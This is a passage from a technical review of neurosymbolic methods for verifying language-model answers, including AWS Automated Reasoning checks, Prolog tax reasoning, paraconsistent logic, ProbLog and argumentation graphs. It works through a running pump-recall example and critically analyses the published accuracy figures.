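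"Smallest" also needs a restriction, because adding the single premise "pump 7 is recalled" is always enough to prove the conclusion. A solver can pick from a list of candidate assumptions, but a person or a model has to write that list and leave the conclusion off it. An approved rule will also need exceptions. If a later document dates pump 7 to January, a first-order solver will not withdraw the March date. At best, it will report that the premises contradict each other, and only if they state that a pump has just one month of manufacture.

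Wang and colleagues present the idea as future work and have not tried it with lawyers. Their annotators disagreed on 19% of cases, mostly about whether a statement needed an extra assumption, so reviewers will probably disagree too. It is also unknown how many assumptions reviewers would have to check for an ordinary contract.

A system can avoid some of this by including the assumption in its answer, as in "Pump 7 is recalled if pumps that leave the Leeds line on 14 March were made there in March." Documents A and B strictly entail this conditional statement, and it gives the pump's owner the likely answer and the one assumption to check with the plant.

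## How many real inputs a solver can judge

A pipeline that withholds its verdict when a translation is doubtful or an assumption is missing will leave many inputs unjudged. Amazon has released the best public figures on how many. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a written policy such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the design and compare it with other methods in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work for Amazon, but they give the counts behind their percentages, so readers can redo the calculations.

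### From a written policy to seven findings

The service translates the policy once, before any customer asks a question. A language model splits the document into passages, picks out the statements it can formalise, and writes variables and rules for each passage. A program then combines the passages and merges variables with similar descriptions, so that rules from different pages can connect. The company can read the rules in simple "if … then" English, try out test questions, and correct mistakes before using the policy.

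The rules contain no "for every", because each variable describes the case at hand. With document A as the policy, the rule might be:

> madeAtLeeds ∧ madeInMarch → isRecalled

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. A solver compares the translations and gives each pair of P and C a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that entail "if P then C" without ruling out P. By default, the service requires all three to agree. The solver then tests the pair against the policy, and the service returns one of seven findings.

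| Finding | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| Too complex | the text or its translation exceeds the size limits |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations do not agree closely enough |
| No translations | the policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | the policy and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Valid | the policy and premises entail the conclusion |
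| Satisfiable | the policy and premises leave the conclusion undetermined |

Only "valid" approves an answer.

An and colleagues use an invented park to show what the solver adds. A ticket costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can also buy credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved that answer, because the ticket comes to $35.75 without credits and they dismissed the credits for lowering the discount. The solver found that buying 15 credits brings the total down to $35.34, which the senior can afford.

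The service checks an answer against the policy, but it takes the facts of the case from the question and the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" makes having $50 a premise. An invented month for pump 7 would presumably become a premise in the same way, and the recall would pass as "valid". AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that if the policy has no variable for fake doctor's notes, the service may approve a student's claim that homework can be late because of a fake note. So the service can check how a chatbot applies document A, but someone else has to compare the facts with document B.

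### 1,689 decisions

The main test uses ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues started with 391 questions on 59 documents. They made faulty answers from good ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 others. They ran every system three times on all 563, which produced 1,689 decisions per system. Amazon's system used unvetted automatic translations of the policies.

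Their main measure is the soundness rate, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This is a test score, unlike the logical soundness of a solver. They aimed for a soundness rate of at least 99% and, within that limit, the highest possible recall, which is the share of valid answers that a checker approves.

The table below also covers two LLM judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with extended thinking (reasoning at length before the verdict). It also includes SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a model. I added a hypothetical checker that approves nothing.

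| System | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Soundness rate | Recall | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 962 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 814 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge | 400 | 35 | 731 | 97.9% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| LLM judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 509 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
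| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 155 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1,056 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 921 | 98.0% | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,131 | 100% | 0% | – |

Amazon's system met its target for soundness, but it turned away 85% of the valid answers.

The older pipelines often produced no verdict. LINC failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 inputs (41%), and a version of Logic-LM that An and colleagues adapted for the test failed on 1,149 (68%). Both translate the background text and the question together for each problem, which is much harder with a policy document than with the few short sentences of a logic puzzle.

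Amazon's system had only five such errors, but it may not have reached a definite verdict on all of the other 1,684 inputs, because "translation ambiguous" and "no translations" count as findings, not errors. Requiring three translations to agree cut approvals from 344 to 179, and many of the lost approvals were probably labelled "translation ambiguous" instead.

That requirement also tests how well agreement between translations works as a filter. Requiring agreement removed 63% of the wrong approvals and 47% of the right ones, which is only moderately better than discarding approvals at random. One likely reason is that all three models translate the answer into the variables of the same policy. If that policy's rules are wrong, the translations can agree perfectly and the verdict will still be wrong.

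Some of the system's caution may come from the extracted rules rather than the solver. An and colleagues gave a panel of three LLM judges these rules in place of the document, with no solver involved. The panel's soundness rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, and its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

The 962 wrong rejections may also include some defensible ones. The judges' prompt used the same seven findings and included a question about any conditions an answer fails to mention. The two judges in the table rejected 45% and 65% of the valid answers. As with the contracts in the previous section, part of the disagreement with the human labels is probably about how much an answer may leave out.

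### What a wrong approval has to cost

A checker can raise its soundness rate by abstaining, as An and colleagues acknowledge, and one that approves nothing scores 100%. A third of the decisions concern answers that are not valid, so a checker that approved 30 inputs at random would wrongly approve about 10 and still score 99.4%. Its recall would be only about 2%, so An and colleagues report both measures.

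Someone who receives an approved answer will care more about how often approvals are wrong. Amazon's system was wrong in 10 of its 179 approvals (5.6%), and the judge with extended thinking was wrong in 49 of 671 (7.3%). With so few errors, a gap of less than two points could easily be chance. An and colleagues prefer the soundness rate because their customers handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but the soundness rate doesn't count the correct answers that a system fails to approve.

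Compared with the judge that used extended thinking, Amazon's system made 39 fewer wrong approvals and 453 more wrong rejections. If a wrong approval costs r times as much as a wrong rejection, the solver comes out ahead when:

> 39r > 453, or r > 11.6

So if a wrong rejection costs $5 in staff time, a wrong approval has to cost more than $58.

Amazon's system made 16.9 right approvals for every wrong one, so if a wrong approval costs more than 16.9 times as much as a wrong rejection (about $85 in this example), it is cheaper to approve nothing and have staff answer every question. By the same arithmetic, LINC does slightly better than Amazon's system whenever r is above 10.4, but that result depends on LINC having made only one wrong approval and could easily change in another test.

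These limits depend on how often the chatbot is right. If a share p of its answers are valid, and both checkers keep the error rates they had in the test, the break-even point becomes:

> r > 5.73 · p/(1 − p)

In the test, p was 67%. If half the answers are valid, the solver needs an r above only 5.7. If 95% are valid, it needs an r above 109, because few bad answers are left to catch and many good ones could be rejected. The upper limit also rises, to about 158.

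### Revising the rejected answers

An and colleagues reply that a rejection is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise the answer using the solver's feedback or pass the question to a person. If revision works, wrong rejections do less harm, which raises r and strengthens the case for using the solver instead of the judge.

They tested revision on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the translations. The share of answers that the checker found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" findings, for which the solver returns one situation where the answer is true and another where it is false. Comparing the two shows the model which condition its answer left out. Within five rounds, revision turned 69% of the satisfiable answers and 83% of the invalid ones into valid ones, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations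 and none of the impossible ones.

"Valid" here means that Amazon's checker approved the answer, not that a person found it correct. The gain was also smaller on the ConditionalQA documents, whose translations nobody had vetted. Approvals rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. The panel of LLM judges disagreed with more than 40% of the final answers that the checker had approved. Many of these disagreements are probably the panel's mistakes, since it rejected about two thirds of the valid answers in the main test.

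The results were more encouraging for 14 questions that the documents cannot answer. Amazon's checker approved an answer to only one of them after revisions based on its feedback. The panel of judges approved answers to nine when it gave the feedback instead, and each of three other methods approved answers to all 14.

Revision could still go wrong in the pump example. When the feedback shows that the recall depends on the month, the model could correctly add "if it was made in March", or it could state as fact that the pump was made in March, and the checker might approve that too. The experiment's prompt included an instruction not to add background knowledge, but the approval rates do not measure how often the model added it anyway.

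### Hours of vetting, seconds of delay

Having people vet the automatic translation improved results in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, which used 62 statements and question-answer pairs. Before vetting, the system approved 11 of the 44 valid items (25%) and 2 of the 18 others. After vetting, it approved 20 of the valid items (45.5%) and none of the others, a soundness rate of 100%.

This is weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. A checker that wrongly approves one bad answer in ten would still reject all 18 bad answers about 15% of the time. Only about a third of the tests were held out during vetting, so the people who corrected the policy could have used the rest to find its faults.

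The vetting took several person-hours, some of them spent on exceptions. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into rules without exceptions. When the chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who had been denied boarding could have a refund, the two rules contradicted each other and the finding was "impossible". Other problems came from the policy's wording. For example, it offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim one.

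Longer documents need far more work. An and colleagues ran the translator on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes per rule, reading all the rules once would take about 49 hours. The company can then use the same rules for every later question until the policy changes.

In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that reduce this effort. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the software now diagnoses failed tests and proposes corrections, and the customer approves every change. This should save time correcting faulty formulas, but the software cannot determine what an airline meant by an unclear sentence.

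Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because it involves several model calls. AWS charges for every request, including those that end in "translation ambiguous". The service accepts only English and cannot check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. A source document can have at most 50,000 characters, so customers have to split longer ones.

An and colleagues also note that tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions are hard to formalise without human help, and that unclear pronouns or unstated time limits can lead to wrong formulas. They add that the faulty answers in their test came from mechanical edits, which may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. This also affects the break-even calculation, which uses the error rates from that test.

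### The advertised 99%

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised the service as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". In the main test, the system detected 14.9% of the correct responses. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, while a checker that approved everything would have scored 67%. The result closest to the advertised figure is the soundness rate, which is a different measure.

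Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president and one of the paper's authors, repeated the claim in an interview, All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). He also said that translating into logic and getting people to agree on rules were among the biggest challenges. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still promised up to 99% accuracy in June 2026.

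The announcement of the correction tools makes a narrower claim, limiting the figure to "unambiguous translations". Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the main test, where all three translations agreed on every approved answer and 5.6% of the approvals were wrong. "Up to" allows for better results with vetted policies, such as the one in the airline test. But buyers can generally expect the service to judge fewer than 99% of answers correctly.

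There is little independent evidence. *The cure?* (2025), by the consultancy tecRacer, describes a trial of the service on an invented insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures and limits cover to 50 zombies per incident. The answer that basic insurance does not cover 51 zombies was "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. In another exchange, the chatbot told a customer with five vampires and ten zombies in the same place that the basic policy covered them. The service returned "satisfiable", but "invalid" looks like the right result, because the rules allow at most four vampires per household and forbid keeping them with zombies. The trial shows that results can vary between runs, but it had only a handful of questions, too few to show how often they do. Nobody outside Amazon seems to have published a larger test.

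### Contracts, insurance and tax

Some systems that use a solver give a verdict on every input. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes one from Fujitsu that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's guidelines. The system turns each guideline into a rule and a set of true-or-false questions, such as whether the agreement sets a deadline of ten days or less for confirming spoken disclosures in writing. A language model answers the questions from the relevant clauses, and the solver Z3 applies the rule.

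On 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified, PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time. GPT-4.1, the model PolicyGuard uses, scored 75.8% without the solver, below the 86.5% that calling everything compliant would score. About half of PolicyGuard's advantage came from writing the guidelines more clearly, since GPT-4.1 alone scored 84.4% when its prompt included the rewritten rules. Across ten runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions were identical.

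It can always give a verdict because each small question has only two answers. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the contract does not support counts as false. This works for questions about what a contract contains, since a missing deadline is itself a reason to object. It would not work for pump 7, where, as shown earlier, the assumption turns a missing month into a verdict of "not recalled".

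In a live insurance trial, people still did most of the work. Recamara, in *SBS Insurance Services' pilot project with alternative AI system*, reports that software from UnlikelyAI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, automated 40% of claims with 99% accuracy and passed more complex decisions to staff. The figures come from SBS and UnlikelyAI, without the number of claims or an explanation of how they measured accuracy. The software may have handled only the easy claims.

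In tax calculations, errors and abstentions can be given a cost in money. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented cases that each require calculating a person's tax. In the solver version, the model translated the law and the case into Prolog, and the system abstained if the program did not run properly within ten seconds.

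They then estimated what a tax service would have to charge per case to cover its mistakes. If the service overstates the tax, it pays the customer the difference. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10%, whichever is larger, it pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Abstaining costs $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

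| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 ± 288 |
| GPT-5 with solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 ± 29 |
| GPT-5 alone, two answers must match | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 ± 270 |
| o3 alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 ± 2,638 |
| o3 with solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 ± 22 |
| GPT-5 with solver and hand-translated law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 ± 10 |

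The solver cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13, but it also cut the correct ones from 76 to 53. Asking GPT-5 twice without a solver, and accepting only matching answers, gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the solver did. The estimated price of asking twice was higher because a few of the remaining errors were expensive, but the range is so wide that asking twice could be cheaper on other cases. Much of the solver's benefit for GPT-5 may therefore come from abstaining when in doubt, which does not require formal logic. With o3, the solver also increased the number of correct answers.

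The best result came when people had already translated the law into Prolog and the model only had to translate the facts of each case, with five similar worked cases as examples. GPT-5 then answered 95 of the 100 cases and got 86 right. The estimated price of about $16 leaves out the cost of translating the law by hand. The nine sections of the tax code had also been edited for the test to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so the translators did not face the unclear wording that took up part of the vetting at Amazon.

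## Formal rules for uncertain and conflicting evidence

The solver pipelines described so far mostly treat each premise as certain and need the premises to agree. Suppose that a third source, document C, reports that pump 7 was made only in Hull. Documents B and C cannot both be right, and nothing in either of them shows which one is wrong. A first-order solver now has these premises:

> Document A: ∀x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x) → Recalled(x))
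>
> Document B: Leeds(p7)
>
> Document C: Hull(p7) ∧ ¬Leeds(p7)

The translation is faithful, and the premises entail that pump 7 is recalled. Document B implies "Leeds(p7) or Recalled(p7)", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Document C then rules out the first part, which leaves Recalled(p7). The same two steps can prove ¬Recalled(p7) or any other statement. Logicians call this property explosion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that classical logic and most standard alternatives have it.

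The contradiction about pump 7 affects the conclusions about every other pump. If the documents cover 5,000 pumps, the solver can prove that every one of them is under recall and also that none is. A pipeline that runs both satisfiability tests will detect the contradiction, but it then has no usable answer about any pump. It can detect the contradiction only if the translation makes the conflict explicit. If the model translates document C as Hull(p7) alone, no premise prevents a pump from being made in both places.

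A person would probably consider the two documents in turn. If B is right, the month is still missing. If C is right, the rule in document A doesn't cover pump 7, but the manufacturer might have recalled it for another fault. The recall is undetermined either way. A solver can do the same by testing every consistent selection of documents and reporting only what follows from all of them. The amount of computation grows quickly, since twenty separate two-sided conflicts allow over a million selections. This method also gives a careful inspection report and an old spreadsheet equal weight.

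### Logics that contain a contradiction

A logic is paraconsistent if contradictions do not entail everything. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains, this makes it possible to call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd. To be paraconsistent, a logic has to block some step of the proof above. Many block the second step, which infers "Y" from "X or Y" and "not X". But that step is usually harmless. Someone who knows that a pump came from Leeds or Hull, but not from Leeds, would like to conclude that it came from Hull.

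*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines such a logic with a language model. The model supplies the truth values of the basic statements, whereas in Logic-LM and LINC it translates a text into formulas. For each statement, the model answers separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it.

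| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | conflicting (a "glut") |
| no | no | unknown (a "gap") |

In one example, the model couldn't verify the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people had reached America long before. It couldn't refute the statement either, because the date is right from a European point of view. The system asks each question repeatedly and stores the majority answer, so that a value can't change during a proof.

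Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete, meaning for completeness that it can derive everything that follows from the premises. This holds because its rules are valid for every possible assignment of values to the basic statements, and the model's stored answers are one such assignment. The same proof would work if the answers came from tossing a coin, as long as the system stored the results. So the theorem guarantees the reasoning from the basic statements, but not the values that the model gives them. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in an extended version with a working program.

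They tested the values on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two factual benchmarks, with six models. Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averages performance on correct and incorrect answers. For the larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, asking both questions instead of one raised macro F1 from 0.657 to 0.736. But the higher score covers only the 58% of pairs to which the models gave a definite value, while the single-question judge had to decide every pair. If accuracy was close to these scores, asking two questions gave about 43 right and 15 wrong verdicts per 100 pairs, and asking one gave about 66 right and 34 wrong. Much of the gain may come from skipping hard cases, as with the tax systems that abstain when in doubt.

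About 30% of the pairs were classified as conflicting, but the share depended heavily on the model. In one breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers and almost never left one unknown, while Claude models both verified and refuted 20% and left 30% unknown. Since the models all judged the same answers, a "conflict" here seems to reflect how a model tends to judge at least as much as the state of the evidence.

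The researchers tested the 2026 program on 200 facts about medicines and 28 rules, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The program derived 712 further statements and had GPT-4o judge them. It found 92 conflicts. In one, the false rule led to the conclusion that Valium is not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted. A classical solver could have proved anything from any one of these conflicts, but this program kept all 92 in place and went on using the other statements. The test does not show how many errors the program would find in a real medical database, because the researchers planted the false rules themselves.

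GPT-4o has knowledge of Valium from its training but none of pump 7. Allen and colleagues give the similar example of "compound7", a name that means nothing to a model, so every statement about it is classed as unknown. They suggest putting retrieved documents into the prompt but have not yet tested this.

With the documents in the prompt, the model should be able to use document B to verify that pump 7 came from Leeds and document C to refute it. Asking for each side separately seems sensible because two of the judges in Xu's test could often find both sides of the evidence after giving a one-sided verdict. The logic would then mark the plant as conflicting and the recall as undetermined, and a question about pump 8 would be unaffected. The model would still have to read the documents correctly, as an LLM judge must, but it would check only one small statement at a time.

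### Putting a probability on each fact

Another approach is to treat the conflict as uncertainty about which document is right. ProbLog, a widely used probabilistic logic language, does this with two ingredients, which *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) describes as certain rules and facts with a stated probability. For pump 7, a program might look like this:

> 0.7 :: leeds(p7).
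>
> 0.4 :: march(p7).
>
> recalled(X) :- leeds(X), march(X).

The first line gives a 70% chance that document B is right and document C is wrong. The second gives a 40% chance that the pump dates from March. The third is document A's rule.

ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts, each called a possible world. It multiplies the probabilities of the facts within each world, then adds up the results for the worlds in which the queried statement is true (*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, 2026).

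| Made in Leeds? | Made in March? | Probability | Does the recall rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | no |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | no |

The answer is 0.28. The pump is from Leeds in some worlds and not in others, so no world contains a contradiction and explosion can't occur. If an inspector confirms that the pump came from Leeds, the program keeps only the first two rows and raises the probability to 0.28/0.70, or 40%.

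A pump owner may find 28% more useful than "undetermined", because it could be reason enough to take the pump out of service until someone finds the date. But ProbLog makes the closed-world assumption, so 28% is only the chance that this rule applies, and the chance of a recall could be higher. If the program had no line about March, the answer would be zero.

None of the three documents contains the numbers 0.7 and 0.4. The 0.4 could come from the plant's production records, as the share of Leeds pumps made in March. That would be a real statistic, but it describes Leeds pumps in general, not pump 7. For other tasks, the numbers can come from a trained neural network, as in *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). If neither source is available, a designer can ask a language model how confident it is. Allen and colleagues warn that such scores are notoriously miscalibrated, so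 statements to which a model gives 70% may not be right 70% of the time. The model can now make up a probability where it would otherwise have made up the month, which may make the result look more careful than it is.

ProbLog also treats the facts that carry probabilities as independent, as *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) notes. If 0.4 is the share of March pumps across the whole company, multiplying it by 0.7 is correct only when Leeds had the same share as everywhere else. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4.

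Treating copied evidence as independent causes a similar error. If two independent reports place the pump in Leeds and each has a 70% chance of being reliable, the chance that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If the second report was copied from the first, the chance is still 70%. A programmer can represent this by making both reports depend on a single uncertain fact, but only if they know about the copying.

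A single probability also doesn't distinguish strong evidence on both sides from no evidence at all, which the two-question method does. A fact may be at 0.5 in either case. Someone who wants to resolve the question would compare the sources in the first case and look for new ones in the second.

### Weighing arguments in a graph

Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a graph whose nodes are arguments. Each link either supports or attacks the argument it points to. Every argument has a base strength between 0 and 1, before its incoming links are counted. A fixed rule then calculates the final strengths, starting with the arguments that no link points to.

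Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model build the graph. Their system, ArgLLM, asks a model for one argument in favour of a claim and one against it, and then for its confidence in each, from 0% to 100%. A deeper version also asks for arguments for and against those two arguments. The usual rule for the calculation is called DF-QuAD. Let b be the base strength of the claim, s the combined strength of its supporters and a that of its attackers:

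Each argument starts with a base strength b between 0 and 1. The strengths of its supporters, s₁, s₂, …, combine into s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the strengths of its attackers combine into a by the same formula. If s ≥ a, the argument's final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a > s, the final strength is b − b(a − s).

So the stronger side pulls the claim towards 1 or 0, by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is.

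For example, the claim that pump 7 was made in Leeds might start with a neutral base strength of 0.5. Document B supports it at 0.8 and document C attacks it at 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. ArgLLM counts anything above 0.5 as true. If the model wrongly scores document C at 0.9, attack exceeds support by 0.1 and the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The verdict changes to false, although the calculation is correct in both cases.

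With one supporter, one attacker and a neutral claim, the verdict depends only on which of the two has the higher score. In larger graphs, it can also depend on how the formula adjusts those scores. Suppose a further argument, with a score of 0.5, attacks document B as an out-of-date list. Document B then drops from 0.8 to 0.4, below document C's 0.6, and the claim ends at 0.4.

Copied evidence can also change the verdict. If a second web page copies document C, two attackers at 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. That exceeds 0.8, so the claim drops to 0.48, even though the copy adds no new information. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments from three models and can merge those with very similar meanings, which should remove some of these duplicates. Merging wouldn't help if two articles made different points but relied on the same source.

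Ng and colleagues also try to make the strengths more reliable by having a separate model grade each argument. The model chooses one of seven verbal labels between "certain" and "uncertain", and a fixed table converts the label into a number. In their main example, two arguments they describe as obviously hallucinated received 0.05. A person can check a label more easily than a bare percentage, but a model still judges which label applies, and the designers chose the number for each label.

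ArgLLM was about as accurate as asking the model to reason in writing, but much of that accuracy came from the model's direct estimate of whether the claim was true. Freedman and colleagues compared starting the graph from that estimate with starting it from a neutral 0.5. With the neutral start and one argument on each side, ArgLLM did worse than asking the model directly in 21 of 22 comparisons. On medical claims, GPT-4o scored 85% when asked directly, 74% with the neutral start and 83% when the graph started from its own estimate.

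The models generated the arguments in these tests from memory, and some were poor. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, one model's supporting argument was that the works were once controversial. This argument received a score of 0.85, even though being controversial doesn't mean the works were banned.

The main attraction is that people can correct the result. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the base strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and that raising the base strength of an argument against the claim never increases it. In one of their examples, a user spotted a fallacy in an attacking argument and cut its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from a wrong "false" to a correct "true". *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) provides a web page where users can move a slider for each argument, add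 their own arguments and upload documents. Correcting a language model's ordinary explanation gives no such assurance, because the model may ignore the correction or change something else.

### Retrieved passages as arguments

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to retrieved evidence. Each passage becomes an argument, which a language model labels as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The model then marks which passages support or contradict each other. The claim and every passage start with a strength of 0.5, so the model supplies no strengths. Code calculates the verdict using a formula other than DF-QuAD.

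Giving every passage the same starting strength avoids badly judged numbers, but it also discards what a reader knows about the sources. If document B is the only support for the claim that pump 7 was made in Leeds and document C is the only attack, the two cancel out and the claim stays at 0.5. ArgRAG counts 0.5 or more as true, so it would accept both this claim and, by the same calculation, the claim that pump 7 was made only in Hull. In the paper's own example, about whether coffee improves thinking, two passages support the claim and one contradicts it, and the claim ends at 0.67. If a user lowers one supporting study to 0.1 and raises the opposing one to 0.9, the claim drops to 0.46 and no longer counts as true.

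In Zhu and colleagues' test on health claims with ten passages each, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1-mini was right 89.8% of the time. The same model scored 83.8% when it answered from memory and 67.0% when it simply read the passages, so reading the evidence made it considerably worse in this test. When ArgRAG classifies every passage as irrelevant, the model answers from memory. This may explain some of ArgRAG's advantage, but not all of it, because ArgRAG also beat answering from memory by six points.

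*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports very different results with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It compares several methods on three fact-checking datasets, using the same retrieved passages within each setting. The only verdicts were true and false, so its AVeriTeC scores can't be compared with those of the four-verdict judges discussed earlier.

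| Method (ten passages, accuracy in %) | AVeriTeC | CONFACT | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers without evidence | 68.0 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| Model reads the passages | 78.0 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| Decision model reads the passages | 80.0 | 76.3 | 86.0 |
| ArgRAG | 62.3 | 68.7 | 79.5 |
| ArgRAG with estimated strengths and link weights | 68.8 | 69.2 | 81.0 |
| Hybrid, used for every claim | 77.9 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
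| Hybrid, used only when it rejects a passage | 80.5 | 78.4 | 84.0 |

(A decision model returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.)

ArgRAG scored below the model that read the passages on all three datasets, and even below the model that had no evidence. Adding estimated strengths and weights helped but did not close the gap. One likely reason is that the labels discard too much information. A passage that settles the question and one that only hints at the answer can both be labelled "supports". On AVeriTeC, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' test, reading the passages helped the model, so the labels had more useful detail to discard.

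The hybrid uses the graph's results as advice for the model. A language model marks pairs of passages that contradict each other, and a decision model scores the credibility of each passage. In each pair, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. A procedure called grounded semantics then determines which passages are acceptable. It accepts every passage that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those passages attack. It then accepts any passage whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. If document B scored 0.7 and document C 0.5, it would accept B and reject C. Finally, the language model reads all the passages, with their scores and a list of the accepted ones, and gives the verdict.

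One question was whether a very hot pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. The passages included a headline about a burn and the text of the same article, which instead described a tear caused by vomiting. The model that only read the passages answered yes. The decision model scored the text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text counted as attacking the headline, and the hybrid correctly answered no.

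The hybrid's best result on AVeriTeC, 80.5%, is a small improvement. The percentages fit a sample of about 200 claims, which would mean the hybrid got five more right than the model that read the passages and one more than the decision model. The procedure accepted every passage in 82% of cases, where the graph therefore added no information. The rule of using the hybrid only when the procedure rejects a passage was chosen after seeing results on these same datasets, so those results may overstate its benefit. On CONFACT, where sources often conflict, the model's accuracy was 78.2% with neither the list of accepted passages nor the credibility scores, and fell to 76.7% when it was given the list alone.

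### Calculated verdicts on debates

For debates, calculating the verdict with DF-QuAD was more accurate than asking a language model for it. Han and colleagues used 2,186 questions about the outcomes of arguments, such as whether a reply changed someone's view or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. A model wrote arguments from each speaker's perspective and judged their strengths, a decision model set the claim's starting strength, and DF-QuAD calculated the verdict, which was right 78.4% of the time. When a language model gave the verdict from the same graph of arguments, with all its numbers, it scored 75.1%.

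This is decent evidence that code combines such numbers better than a language model does, at least when the model's written reasoning is switched off, as it was here. But the decision model scored 77.0% without any graph, so the calculation added 1.4 points to the starting estimate, and the language model would have done better by repeating that estimate. The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the calculation corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

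ArgLLM, which writes one argument for and one against without following the speakers, scored only 64.6% in its deeper version.

Predicting who wins a debate is also different from deciding what the evidence shows. An audience may well respond to the number and strength of the arguments on each side, which is roughly what the formula adds up. But a single production record can outweigh any number of weaker sources about where pump 7 was made. Han and colleagues' debate method scored 76.4% on the AVeriTeC passages, slightly less than the model that just read them.

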